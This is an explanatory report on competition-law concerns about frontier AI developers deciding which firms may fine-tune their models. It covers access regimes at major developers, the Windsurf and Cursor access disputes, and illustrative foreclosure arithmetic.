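# Antitrust and competition concerns when frontier AI developers choose which firms may customize their models

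## What does it mean for a developer to choose who may customize its model?

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. A few frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable ones. They sell access to their models and decide which customers, if any, may customize a model by training it further. This matters for competition because many customers sell products, such as coding assistants, that compete with the developer's own.

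A developer that lets only vetted customers train its model further may end up protecting large established firms, and its own products, from newcomers. But further training can weaken a model's safeguards, so the developer has some reason to check who is doing it. Both the competition concern and the safety argument depend on what further training gives customers that they can't get another way, and on who can buy it today.

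### Fine-tuning, prompting and retrieval

A language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns one piece of text into another. Fine-tuning is further training that changes those weights to suit a task or a customer. In the commonest version, supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies example inputs *x*, each paired with the output *y* that it wants. The training software calculates how probable the model currently makes *y*, works out which small change to each weight would make *y* more probable, and applies that change. If θ stands for the weights and η for the size of the step, one step is

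$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Reinforcement fine-tuning uses a grader instead of example answers. The model produces several attempts at each prompt, the grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Google Cloud puts the usual dataset at hundreds to thousands of labelled examples for supervised fine-tuning and dozens to a few hundred prompts for reinforcement fine-tuning, both small amounts by the standards of AI training.

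Prompting and retrieval do not change a model's weights. In prompting, the customer writes instructions, perhaps with a few examples, and sends them with every request. In retrieval (often called "retrieval-augmented generation", or RAG), software searches the customer's documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Retrieval suits information that changes, such as a price list. Anyone with ordinary access to a model can do both, so the dispute over customization is about fine-tuning.

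The best-documented evidence of what a customer loses by having only prompts and retrieval comes from a vendor's promotional success stories. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) reports that the job site Indeed shortened its prompts by 80% by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo. The lower cost per message let Indeed go from sending under a million messages a month to about 20 million. The legal AI company Harvey tried prompting, retrieval and ordinary fine-tuning, and then had OpenAI build it a model with the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of case law (a token is a word or part of one). Lawyers preferred that model's answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time. Both comparisons used models from 2023 and 2024, and better base models have probably closed some of the gap since. Google still advises customers to start with prompting and to fine-tune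 if errors persist. Mistral's *Fine-tuning* still describes the method as working "significantly better than prompting", though the French developer has deprecated the service that the page covers.

### Why the developer holds the key

A customer can't fine-tune a closed model for itself because, as the formula above shows, every step needs the weights, both to calculate the change and to store the result. A closed model's weights stay on servers that the developer or a licensed cloud company controls, and customers reach the model through an API, an interface that accepts a request and returns an answer. So the customer uploads its data and the provider does the training. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock (Preview)* (2024) describes an example in which Amazon's cloud division trained a private copy of one of Anthropic's models for each customer and ran it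 on its own service.

A customer who received only the product of the training would still depend on the provider. Google's reinforcement service uses a technique called LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. For a block of weights 4,096 numbers wide and 4,096 tall, about 16.8 million in all, a LoRA adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many, and it does nothing without the block it modifies. The customer still pays the provider for every request, often at a premium. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists the price of running a tuned model as 1.5 times that of the base model for Gemini 3 and later. If the provider retires the base model, the customer also loses the customized one.

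With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and fine-tune them on their own or rented machines, subject to the licence. The developer can't take back copies people already have.

### Four access regimes

For a closed model, a developer can run fine-tuning in four ways:

- **Self-serve access.** Any paying customer who accepts the standard terms can upload data and start a training job.
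- **Vetted access.** The service exists, but only customers whom the provider has checked and approved may use it.
- **Bespoke projects.** The developer's own staff train a model with one customer under a negotiated contract. Price and scale do much of the selecting here, even where nobody turns an applicant away.
- **None.** Customers can use the model, but nobody outside the developer can train it.

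A single company can run several of these at once for different models, and most do.

### OpenAI's wind-down

OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning in August 2023, and by April 2024 thousands of organizations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. OpenAI is now closing the service in three steps, according to its developer documentation. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting training jobs from organizations that had never run one. On July 2, it cut off those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. On January 6, 2027, it will stop accepting new jobs from the remaining customers.

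OpenAI sorted customers by whether they had used the service before, without asking who they were or what they wanted it for, so none of this was vetting. The rule favoured established users over newcomers, but only for eight months and only on older models. Customers in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* said the available models were versions of GPT-4.1 for supervised fine-tuning and o4-mini, a small reasoning model, for reinforcement fine-tuning. OpenAI never opened self-serve tuning of its GPT-5 or GPT-6 models, so nobody lost the right to customize its best systems in the wind-down.

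OpenAI's remaining fine-tuned models will shut down soon. According to its *Deprecations*, fine-tuned versions of o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano were due to shut down on October 23, 2026. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will shut down on January 14, 2027, along with the models customers have fine-tuned from them. A company that trains one of those fine-tuned models on the last permitted day will have eight days to use it. OpenAI says some customers may be able to keep a model running past its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity through its sales team, which in practice is an option for large accounts.

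OpenAI's stated reason is falling demand. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which the company told developers that newer models follow instructions much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". The quoted passages don't mention safety. The explanation is plausible, since smaller developers have cut back too. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, ended its fine-tuning feature in September 2025. But Google has been adding models to its tuning service over the same months, so some demand must remain. Laurie Voss of the software company Arize, whom Sawers also quotes, thinks most firms have given up on training, while a few, such as the coding-tool makers Cursor and Cognition, train more than ever with their own specialist teams. Sawers was writing for Tessl, which sells tools for working around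 the model instead of retraining it, so the article has a commercial slant. If Voss is right, the firms that still care about fine-tuning include some of the developers' most direct competitors in coding products.

It is unclear whether OpenAI still customizes models for individual clients. Its custom-models program, which it expanded in April 2024, offered "assisted fine-tuning" with OpenAI's engineers and, for customers with very large datasets, fully custom-trained models. The South Korean telecoms operator SK Telecom used assisted fine-tuning, and its satisfaction score for customer-service tasks rose from 3.6 out of 5 with GPT-4 to 4.5. On May 8, 2026, OpenAI added a note to the program's announcement about the end of the self-serve platform, but the note doesn't mention the program itself. OpenAI staff have also worked with enterprises on a method called Agent RFT, which trains a reasoning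 model while it uses the customer's software tools. Zi presented several such cases in *Fine Tuning the Enterprise*. Some firms have therefore been able to negotiate customization, but OpenAI publishes no terms that a newcomer could rely on to get it.

### What the other companies offer

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, with its own rules and dates. In February 2026, it announced that new customers had until March 31 to sign up for GPT-4o fine-tuning, and that existing customers could continue after that. According to Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, as it stood in June 2026, o4-mini is open to customers generally, while access to GPT-5 is "gated and available by invitation only". The document directs interested customers to their Microsoft account team, but gives no criteria for an invitation and no reason for restricting access.

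Anthropic has opened only one model, Claude 3 Haiku, to general fine-tuning, and that offer has lapsed. Elaprolu, who heads AWS's Generative AI Innovation Center, announced that from early 2024 customers could work with AWS and Anthropic staff to tune Claude models for their own needs. Customers could later tune Claude 3 Haiku, then Anthropic's smallest model, themselves. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described its Bedrock platform as the only managed service for tuning any Claude model. Bedrock ran the self-serve jobs in a single region. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* shows Claude 3 Haiku entering "Legacy" status in that region on March 10, 2026, which bars new fine-tuning jobs, and shutting down on September 10. Sawers's remark in May that customers could still tune Claude on Bedrock was therefore already out of date. Anthropic's *Service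 Specific Terms* provide only that the company "may offer" fine-tuning, which does not oblige it to.

Google is the main frontier developer still widening self-serve access. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, supervised fine-tuning became generally available, with no approval list, for three Gemini 3 models on October 19, 2026 and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on November 20. All four belong to the Flash line, Google's faster and cheaper models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and mid-November but did not announce tuning for any of them.

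Amazon is both a cloud company and a model developer. As of July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Amazon's own Nova and Titan models, Claude 3 Haiku, and seven of Meta's open-weight Llama models. By the end of September, every model on that list from another company had reached Legacy status or shut down, so only Amazon's own were still open to new jobs. This is weak evidence of self-preferencing, meaning better treatment of a platform's own products than of rival ones, because the outside models were old and Amazon lets customers tune other companies' models by other routes. AWS's *Fine-tune Amazon Nova models with reinforcement fine-tuning* points Bedrock customers to a separate interface for fine-tuning open-weight models, and Amazon's SageMaker service offers such tuning too. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning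 for 12 additional models* (2026) covers models from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, as well as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b.

Mistral has replaced self-serve tuning with two options. Enterprises can apply through a contact form to use Forge, a system for training models on their own data. Mistral names ASML, Ericsson and the European Space Agency among Forge's early partners. Everyone else can download model weights. According to its *Changelog*, Mistral released Mistral Medium 3.5 with open weights in April 2026 and plans to release the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has been in preview since October.

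| Company | Models customers can fine-tune | Who may do it | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, until January 6, 2027 | Existing, recently active users | Self-serve, closing; status of bespoke program unclear |
| Microsoft | o4-mini; GPT-5 (position in June 2026) | Customers generally for o4-mini; invited customers for GPT-5 | Self-serve and vetted |
| Anthropic | No public offer | Nobody, on published terms | None |
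| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash Lite, 3.1 Flash Lite | Any cloud customer | Self-serve; none announced for Gemini 4 |
| AWS | Amazon Nova models; open-weight models on Bedrock and SageMaker | Any cloud customer | Self-serve |
| Mistral | Open-weight models such as Medium 3.5; custom models through Forge | Anyone with the hardware; enterprises on application | Open weights and bespoke |

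### Where vetted-only fine-tuning exists

GPT-5, as offered by Microsoft, is the one clear case of a leading developer's model that only approved customers may fine-tune. Microsoft announced this "gated" general availability in May 2026. But GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and is no longer a top model. OpenAI will retire it from its own API on December 11, 2026, and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol in its place.

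No developer publicly offers fine-tuning for the newest models, such as the GPT-6 series, Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, even to vetted customers. Private arrangements may exist, but there is no public example yet of a developer offering fine-tuning of a current top model only to vetted customers, so criticisms of how this would affect competition are predictions for now.

Restrictions on *using* a model are far more common than restrictions on customizing one, and people easily confuse the two. Google offers cybersecurity versions of its Gemini 4 models only to customers on the approved list of its Fairwind Program. Those customers can send requests to the models but gain no right to train them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations a model with strong hacking abilities, also concerns access, as do proposals for government-approved customer lists.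 Such programs are useful evidence of how developers choose between customers, but weaker evidence about fine-tuning, because a firm without access has no product at all, while a firm that has access but can't fine-tune can still compete using prompts and retrieval. Approval lists can also be temporary. In November 2026, Google dropped the list for AlphaGenome, its genetics model, and opened the model to any cloud customer.

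### The competition vocabulary

Economists call the supply of an input the upstream market, and the supply of products made with it the downstream market. The foundation model is upstream, and the right to fine-tune it is part of what the developer sells there. A coding assistant or legal research tool built on the model is downstream. A firm active at both levels is vertically integrated. OpenAI sells models to makers of coding tools and also sells its own coding agent, Codex. Google sells Gemini and also CodeMender, which finds and fixes security flaws in software. A developer that only sells models loses a sale if it refuses a customer's request to fine-tune. An integrated developer may recover some of the lost revenue when the weakened customer's users switch to the developer's own product.

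Integration doesn't prove favouritism, and the public record has examples pointing the other way. Google made Gemini 4 Hydrogen generally available on November 12, 2026, a week before CodeMender supported it. (Google's own engineers may of course have had the model earlier.)

A refusal does lasting damage to competition only if the customer has no alternative supplier. That depends on the developer's market power, which is its ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing so many customers that the change becomes unprofitable. A high degree of market power is called dominance in EU and UK law and monopoly power in US law. A small developer with many good rivals can generally choose its customers as it likes.

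The law also treats one firm's decision differently from an agreement among firms. A developer that decides alone not to supply a rival is making what lawyers call a unilateral refusal to deal. This falls under Section 2 of the Sherman Act in the US, Article 102 of the EU treaty, or the Chapter II prohibition in the UK, all of which require some proof of market power. If several developers agree on whom to exclude, Section 1, Article 101 and Chapter I apply, and those rules can cover firms that are not dominant on their own. Similar behaviour isn't enough to show an agreement. Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI all withdrew self-serve fine-tuning, but each could have done so because the service was no longer profitable.

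## How can selective access to customization shut out rivals?

Economists call it foreclosure when a firm weakens or excludes a rival by denying it an input it needs, or by supplying a worse version. A developer that controls who may fine-tune its models could do this by refusing a company whose product competes with its own, or by setting checks that only large firms can afford. It could also favour companies in which it holds shares, or learn from the data that customers upload for training. Similar cases exist for each of these practices, but most concern whether a firm can use a model at all, and there is little evidence on customization itself.

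### What a refusal costs and what it earns

In this invented example, a developer supplies its model to a rival coding tool with 100 users. The developer earns a profit of $6 per user from supplying the rival and $15 per user of its own coding tool. If it refuses to supply the rival at all, it loses 100 × $6 = $600. It recovers money only from users who leave the rival and choose the developer's tool. If 60 users leave and 80% of them switch to the developer, it gains 48 users and $720, so refusal is profitable. If only 30 leave and the same share switch, it gains 24 users and $360, so refusal loses money.

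Now suppose the developer keeps selling the rival ordinary access but denies it fine-tuning, which accounts for $1 of the $6. The rival's product gets somewhat worse, and 20 of its 100 users leave. The developer loses $1 on each of the 80 who stay and $6 on each of the 20 who leave, $200 in all. It would earn $300 if all 20 switched to its own product, so denying fine-tuning is profitable if more than two thirds of them switch.

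| Developer's decision (illustrative) | Users who leave the rival | Share of them who switch to the developer | Loss | Gain | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all supply | 60 | 80% | $600 | $720 | +$120 |
| Refuse all supply | 30 | 80% | $600 | $360 | −$240 |
| Deny fine-tuning only | 20 | 80% | $200 | $240 | +$40 |
| Deny fine-tuning only | 20 | 50% | $200 | $150 | −$50 |

If *L* is the number of users who leave and *s* is the share of them who switch to the developer, full refusal pays when the left-hand condition below holds, and denying fine-tuning pays when the right-hand one does:

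$$15\,s\,L > 600 \qquad\qquad 15\,s\,L > 100 + 5L$$

If 80% of departing users switch to the developer's tool, full refusal is profitable only when more than 50 users leave the rival, while denying fine-tuning is profitable once 15 leave. Denying fine-tuning is also harder for outsiders to notice, because the rival still has a working product. But it will drive away 15 users only if fine-tuning improves substantially on prompts and retrieval, which it may not do with newer models. Neither kind of denial is profitable if fewer than 40% of departing users choose the developer's tool, since $6 is 40% of $15.

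The table leaves out several effects that matter in real cases. Some of the rival's users may keep buying the model directly from the developer, which reduces the revenue the developer loses by refusing. If computing capacity is short, the developer can sell the freed capacity to other customers, and refusal may then cost it nothing. But refusal can also cost the developer more if it frightens other customers into arranging a second supplier.

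### Windsurf, 2025

Windsurf makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It had about $100 million in annualized revenue by April 2025, according to *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a Vanderbilt University report arguing that AI developers should treat similar customers alike. In May 2025, Windsurf wrote in a blog post, *SWE-1* (Cognition, 2025), that its customers used Anthropic's Claude models most. (Cognition later bought Windsurf and now hosts its old posts.) Anthropic had launched its own coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

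In early May, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, though neither company had announced a deal. Later that month, Anthropic released Claude 4 without giving Windsurf direct access. Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Cognition's agent Devin all had direct access at launch, according to Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025).

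At the start of June, Anthropic told Windsurf it was also withdrawing nearly all direct capacity for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet models. Windsurf complained in Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) that it had received less than a week's notice and had been "continuously willing to pay for the capacity". It removed the models for free users, sought capacity from other companies that host Claude, and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. Customers could still use Claude with their own Anthropic API key, but developers found this more expensive and more complicated.

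Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan attributed the decision mainly to OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also cited limited computing capacity, which Anthropic was expanding with Amazon.

OpenAI never bought Windsurf. OpenAI's exclusive right to negotiate expired in July, Fortune (2025) reported, and Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of his colleagues. Google paid about $2.4 billion for the talent and a technology licence, according to Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025). On July 14, Cognition agreed to buy the rest of the company. Wu (2025), in *Cognition’s acquisition of Windsurf*, told Cognition's staff that they were getting an editor "now with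 full access to the latest Claude models". Windsurf's paying customers got access to Claude Sonnet 4 on July 16.

The order of events suggests that protecting Claude Code was not Anthropic's main motive. Cognition competes with Claude Code just as Windsurf did, and Anthropic had given Devin the new model at launch. Windsurf lost its access when OpenAI appeared as a buyer and regained it within days of OpenAI's departure. Capacity may well have been short, but a general shortage doesn't explain why Windsurf lost nearly all its access while its competitors got a new model. Kaplan's first reason fits the facts better, and it is also a competitive reason. By withdrawing the editor's most popular models before any takeover had happened, Anthropic made Windsurf a less valuable purchase for OpenAI, its chief rival.

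How much losing Claude hurt Windsurf is hard to measure. In an interview for TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI’s model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025), Akshat Agarwal, who ran product and strategy at Windsurf, called Claude's return the "users' #1 request" but said usage had not dropped significantly during the outage. As a Windsurf executive, he had a clear incentive to say so. Ramzanali and Rajan cite press reports that customers left for competing tools, but give no numbers. Wu put Windsurf's annualized revenue at $82 million in July, compared with the $100 million reported in April, but the two figures may not measure the same thing.

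Even if lost Claude users explained the whole difference, an 18% fall is well short of the 50% at which full refusal breaks even in the example. But Anthropic's costs were lower than in the example, because customers with their own keys still paid Anthropic.

### Had Windsurf customized the model it lost?

Ramzanali and Rajan write that Windsurf's default model was an Anthropic model "that Windsurf had fine-tuned". If so, Windsurf would be the clearest case of a developer taking customization away from a competitor.

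Windsurf's publications suggest otherwise. In its undated product documentation, Windsurf described two chat models it had trained from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, and listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet separately, among models from outside companies. When it introduced its SWE-1 models in May 2025, it contrasted them with the "off-the-shelf models" its editor had been using. In its statement on the cut-off, Windsurf complained at length about lost capacity but didn't mention losing a custom model, which would have been a much stronger grievance. The models Anthropic withdrew were Sonnet models, but it opened only Claude 3 Haiku to general fine-tuning. The two companies could have had a private arrangement, but Ramzanali and Rajan describe none, and their claim is probably a mistake.

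The Windsurf case is about access, but it does show that a company that can't customize the model it wants can customize a different one. *Introducing SWE-1.5* (Teo, Jha and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cognition took a strong open-source model and trained it by reinforcement learning inside Windsurf's own agent software. By Cognition's account, the result came close to the best models on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks, and ran 13 times as fast as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The work also took a cluster of thousands of Nvidia's then-newest chips and a hand-picked group of senior engineers, resources few start-ups could match.

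### Cursor and the restrictions of 2026

In January 2026, Anthropic stopped xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, from using Claude through Cursor, the largest independent coding tool, though Cursor kept its own access. Ramzanali and Rajan call this an abuse of a gatekeeper's role because Anthropic blocked its customer's customer. But xAI builds frontier models, so the decision looks more like Anthropic's reluctance to sell to OpenAI than an attempt to drive out a small toolmaker.

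SpaceX absorbed xAI in February and completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion in shares in August, Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters. SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to Fortune (2026), and was already training a model jointly with Cursor.

OpenAI gave notice two weeks after SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI proposed to stop supplying Cursor on November 12 and ruled out supplying future models, including the forthcoming Astra. It wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. The Cursor contract gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change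 of owner.

In *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), Arnal Dayaratna, an analyst at the research firm IDC, accepted that OpenAI had grounds to worry about distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. But Dayaratna also saw a commercial motive, arguing that OpenAI was giving up Cursor's revenue to strengthen Codex by removing a leading alternative. This is the trade-off in the arithmetic above, between income from supply and new users of the developer's own tool. Nobody has published the real figures, but Cursor put OpenAI's share of its traffic at only about 5%, which would make both the loss and the gain small.

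In the end, the cut-off never took effect. OpenAI let the November deadline slip and on December 2 announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the tool now carries the whole GPT-6 family and that the deal adds protections on the use of OpenAI's outputs. If OpenAI's worry was misuse of those outputs, a better contract and some technical controls were apparently enough to deal with it, and a complete refusal went further than the worry required. (It may also be that SpaceX accepted the controls only because OpenAI had threatened to leave.)

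SpaceX got 76 days' notice, then an extension, then a deal, while Windsurf got less than a week. The contracts explain part of the difference, since OpenAI gave the longest notice its agreement with Cursor provided for. Bargaining power may explain some of the rest. Anthropic kept supplying Cursor after the takeover, although a rival developer now owned it. IDC thought access to SpaceX's computing capacity was a plausible reason, though that is a guess about motive. If it's right, a rival with something to trade can keep access that a start-up would lose, and there is no obvious reason why permission to fine-tune would work differently.

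Anthropic's other restrictions in 2026 were mostly about price. In January, it stopped outside coding tools such as OpenCode from running on customers' flat-rate Claude subscriptions. According to the timeline in *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a post on a personal blog, those tools had been identifying themselves to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic said outside tools caused faults it couldn't diagnose, and that many users preferred the simpler explanation of cost.

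On April 5, Claude subscriptions also stopped covering OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. Subscribers could keep using it with an API key or by buying extra usage, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers*. Anthropic softened the rule in May, when it announced monthly credits of $20 to $200 for automated use outside Claude Code, with usage charged at its normal API prices.

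These tools can all still use Claude. But a heavy user now pays a flat rate for the model inside Claude Code and, once the credit runs out, pays by the token inside a competing tool, so the competing tool has to be enough better to justify the extra expense. The cost explanation is still credible. According to The Next Web (2026), flat-rate plans had been subsidizing a kind of use that Anthropic never priced for. Anthropic can also limit the pace of work in its own tool but not in other companies' tools.

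A developer could similarly offer fine-tuning to everyone, but at a premium that it doesn't charge its own products. That remains hypothetical, although Google does charge other companies more to run a tuned model than an untuned one.

### Terms against competing products

Anthropic's terms of service prohibit customers from building competing products or training competing models, according to thenote.app's summary of the January dispute over xAI. In its August statement, OpenAI accused xAI of breaking OpenAI's terms and said xAI's own terms are similar. Such restrictions are therefore common among frontier developers.

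A ban on training competing models protects the developer against distillation, but a ban on competing *products* is much broader when the developer sells its own coding agent. Read literally, it would cover Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot. Anthropic has supplied all three, so it evidently doesn't read the clause that way. But a developer could start enforcing such a clause literally once a customer's product does well, and a company that plans to spend a year building around a fine-tuned model has to consider that risk.

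The ban on training competing models could also make it harder for a start-up that can't fine-tune a closed model to fine-tune an open one instead, as Cognition did. The start-up would still need good training examples. The cheapest source is often a stronger closed model, but these terms may prohibit using its outputs. Cognition created its training tasks by hand, which might be too expensive for a smaller company.

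### Why not simply charge more?

An old objection to theories like these, often associated with economists at the University of Chicago, is that a monopolist gains nothing by excluding a downstream rival because it can already take the whole profit upstream.

Suppose customers pay $20 a month for a coding tool that costs $5 to run, not counting the model, and that the model costs nothing to supply. The most anyone can make is $15 per user. A developer with the only adequate model can collect all of that by charging toolmakers $15 for the model, without selling a tool itself. If a rival finds a way to run its tool for $4, the developer can charge that rival up to $16, which is more than the $15 it would make by replacing the rival. The developer can therefore collect the whole monopoly profit through the price of the model, and refusing to supply rivals wouldn't increase it.

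By this argument, a true monopolist would have raised the fee for the rival with 100 users from $6 to about $15 per user. Refusal would then cost the developer $1,500 in fees and bring in at most $1,500, even if every user switched to the developer.

This argument holds only if the developer can collect its full profit through the fee, and often it can't. Competition from other models may hold the fee down. A developer that sells at one published price per token can't easily charge coding tools more than it charges hospitals. A toolmaker facing a higher fee will also send its easier requests to a cheaper model, as Windsurf could do with the more than 20 models it offers. The gap between $6 and $15 can then persist, which leaves the developer with a motive to exclude the rival. But competition between models also gives the rival other models to use. Exclusion is profitable only if those models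 are good enough to restrain the developer's price but not good enough to keep the rival's users, so much depends on how easily customers can switch.

The argument also leaves out future profit. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a 2002 paper by the economists Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman on tying, which means selling one product only together with another. Carlton and Waldman showed how a monopolist can use tying to protect its position, particularly in industries with rapid innovation and short-lived products. A future challenger often starts with a product that works alongside the monopolist's, and it needs the earnings from that product to pay for replacing the monopolist's own. A monopolist that takes those earnings away early enough prevents the challenge, which can be worth a loss today. The same reasoning applies to refusing supply.

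Some coding tool companies have begun to compete with the AI developers whose models they relied on. Windsurf first relied on other companies' models, then used what it learned from its editor to train SWE-1, and said it aimed to surpass every research lab's models at software engineering. Cursor went from reselling models to training one with SpaceX.

A developer may also want its own tool for information that no fee can buy. Windsurf explained in Cognition's post that its editor shows, across a large number of users, which steps a model completes alone and where a person has to step in, and that the company learns from this what to train next. A developer that only sells the model sees the requests and replies, but often can't tell whether the programmer kept the code. Each user who moves to the developer's own tool is therefore worth more than the $15 in the example. These points make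 the Chicago objection fairly weak for AI coding tools. The objection is stronger for something like a hospital's record system, whose maker is unlikely to start training frontier models.

### The cost of approval

A developer can also keep small firms out without refusing any of them. Suppose that getting and keeping approval to fine-tune a model costs $200,000 a year in security audits, record-keeping and legal work, most of which doesn't depend on the customer's size. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 million a year, but 10% for one that takes in $2 million.

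If fine-tuning would add 2% of revenue to each company's profit, it is worth $1 million to the larger one and $40,000 to the smaller. The larger company applies and the smaller one doesn't. This can happen without the developer intending it, and it leaves no refusal for anyone to complain about.

The best real example is Microsoft, which offers GPT-5 fine-tuning by invitation only. A large customer probably already knows its Microsoft account team, while a start-up may not have one. But Microsoft hasn't published its criteria or costs, so outsiders can't tell whether it has turned small companies away or whether approval costs anything like $200,000.

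The negotiations over Cursor give a rough idea of how much work vetting can involve. OpenAI wrote that it uses custom contracts with large partners to make sure that they comply with its terms and that the integration is safe at scale. It credited the December agreement to "important technical progress" by teams at both companies. SpaceX, which investors valued at $2.64 trillion in June, could afford three months of such work. But the dispute was about access and involved a customer that OpenAI openly distrusted, so routine approval for fine-tuning ought to take much less work.

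Delays can also put firms at a disadvantage. Windsurf went nearly two months without direct access to Claude 4 while its main competitors had it. Waiting that long for approval would do similar harm to a newcomer but wouldn't affect an established customer that already had approval. Small companies may be riskier customers if they have nobody to look after security, and in that case part of the extra burden reflects a real difference in risk.

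### Companies in which the developer has invested

OpenAI's Startup Fund has invested in the legal AI company Harvey, one of the few firms known to have received a custom model from a frontier developer. Ramzanali and Rajan conclude that OpenAI has an incentive to favour Harvey over other legal start-ups.

As an investor in Harvey, OpenAI has an incentive to deny Harvey's competitors the same customization service, but nobody has shown that it acted on that incentive. None of them is on record as having been refused. OpenAI also did similar work for SK Telecom, an established telecom company. The investment did not tie Harvey to OpenAI, since Harvey now also uses other developers' models.

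A developer with only a small stake in a favoured firm also has little reason to shut out that firm's rivals. In the example of the rival with 100 users, suppose the developer has no coding tool of its own but owns 10% of a favoured firm that makes a profit of $15 per user. Each user who moves from the rival to that firm brings the developer the usual $6 for supplying the model, plus $1.50 as its share of the profit. Denying the rival fine-tuning cost the developer $200, but it would collect only $150 even if all 20 departing users went to the favoured firm. On these invented numbers, denial would be profitable only if the developer owned more than about 27% of the firm.

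A developer is more likely to favour a firm when doing so costs it nothing. Its engineers can take on only so many bespoke projects, and if two legal start-ups offer the same price, even a small stake in one of them could decide which one the developer helps. According to Ramzanali and Rajan, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, found that a large cloud company had given a start-up lower priority for scarce chips so that it could serve an AI developer it had partnered with. That case concerned computing capacity and isn't direct evidence about fine-tuning, but a shortage of engineers would create the same temptation to favour affiliated firms.

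A developer's investment in a firm doesn't guarantee the firm good treatment either. OpenAI's fund led an $8 million round for Cursor's maker in October 2023, and less than three years later OpenAI gave Cursor notice.

### Learning from customers' training data

The last mechanism works through *granting* customization, because the training data a customer uploads can reveal more to the provider than ordinary use does. Valuable examples in everyday requests are mixed in with thousands of trivial ones, but for fine-tuning the customer picks out the cases that matter and attaches the answers it considers right. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer also supplies a grader, which amounts to a written account of good work in its trade. A developer planning a competing product would find all of this useful, and would also learn something just from seeing whose tuned models are heavily used.

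Ramzanali and Rajan list copycat products built from customers' data among the abuses that could spread to AI from neighbouring markets. The best-known example involves Amazon, which promised the European Commission in December 2022 that it would stop using non-public data about independent sellers in its own retail business. The Commission closed the case without finding that Amazon had broken the law.

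There is no public evidence that a frontier developer has used a customer's fine-tuning data to build a competing product. In the best-documented case of copying in AI, a customer, xAI, trained its Grok model on the outputs of its supplier, OpenAI. Contracts can forbid a developer to train its general models on customers' data, but they may not stop its staff from noticing which tasks customers pay to tune models for. Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, called competition with API customers a "delicate question for all of the labs".

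Vetting could make the problem worse if an applicant has to describe its planned product to an AI developer that may later want to build the same thing. A coding start-up worried about this can withhold its best training examples, but its fine-tuned model will then be worse than that of a customer with less to fear, such as a bank.

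## Do frontier developers have enough market power for this to matter?

To judge whether a rejected customer has good alternatives, competition authorities usually decide which products compete closely enough to count as one market, then assess how strong the developer is in that market. The first step matters a lot because the same company can have half of one market and almost none of another.

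### How authorities define a market

The usual method is the hypothetical monopolist test. The authority picks a narrow group of products and asks whether a single firm selling all of them would make more money by raising the price 5 to 10% and keeping it there. If so, the group is a market, because buyers lack good enough alternatives. If too many buyers would switch, the authority adds the products they would switch to and repeats the test.

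How many is too many depends on the profit margin. If *m* is the margin as a fraction of the price and *x* is the price rise, the firm breaks even when it loses this fraction of its sales:

$$L = \frac{x}{x+m}$$

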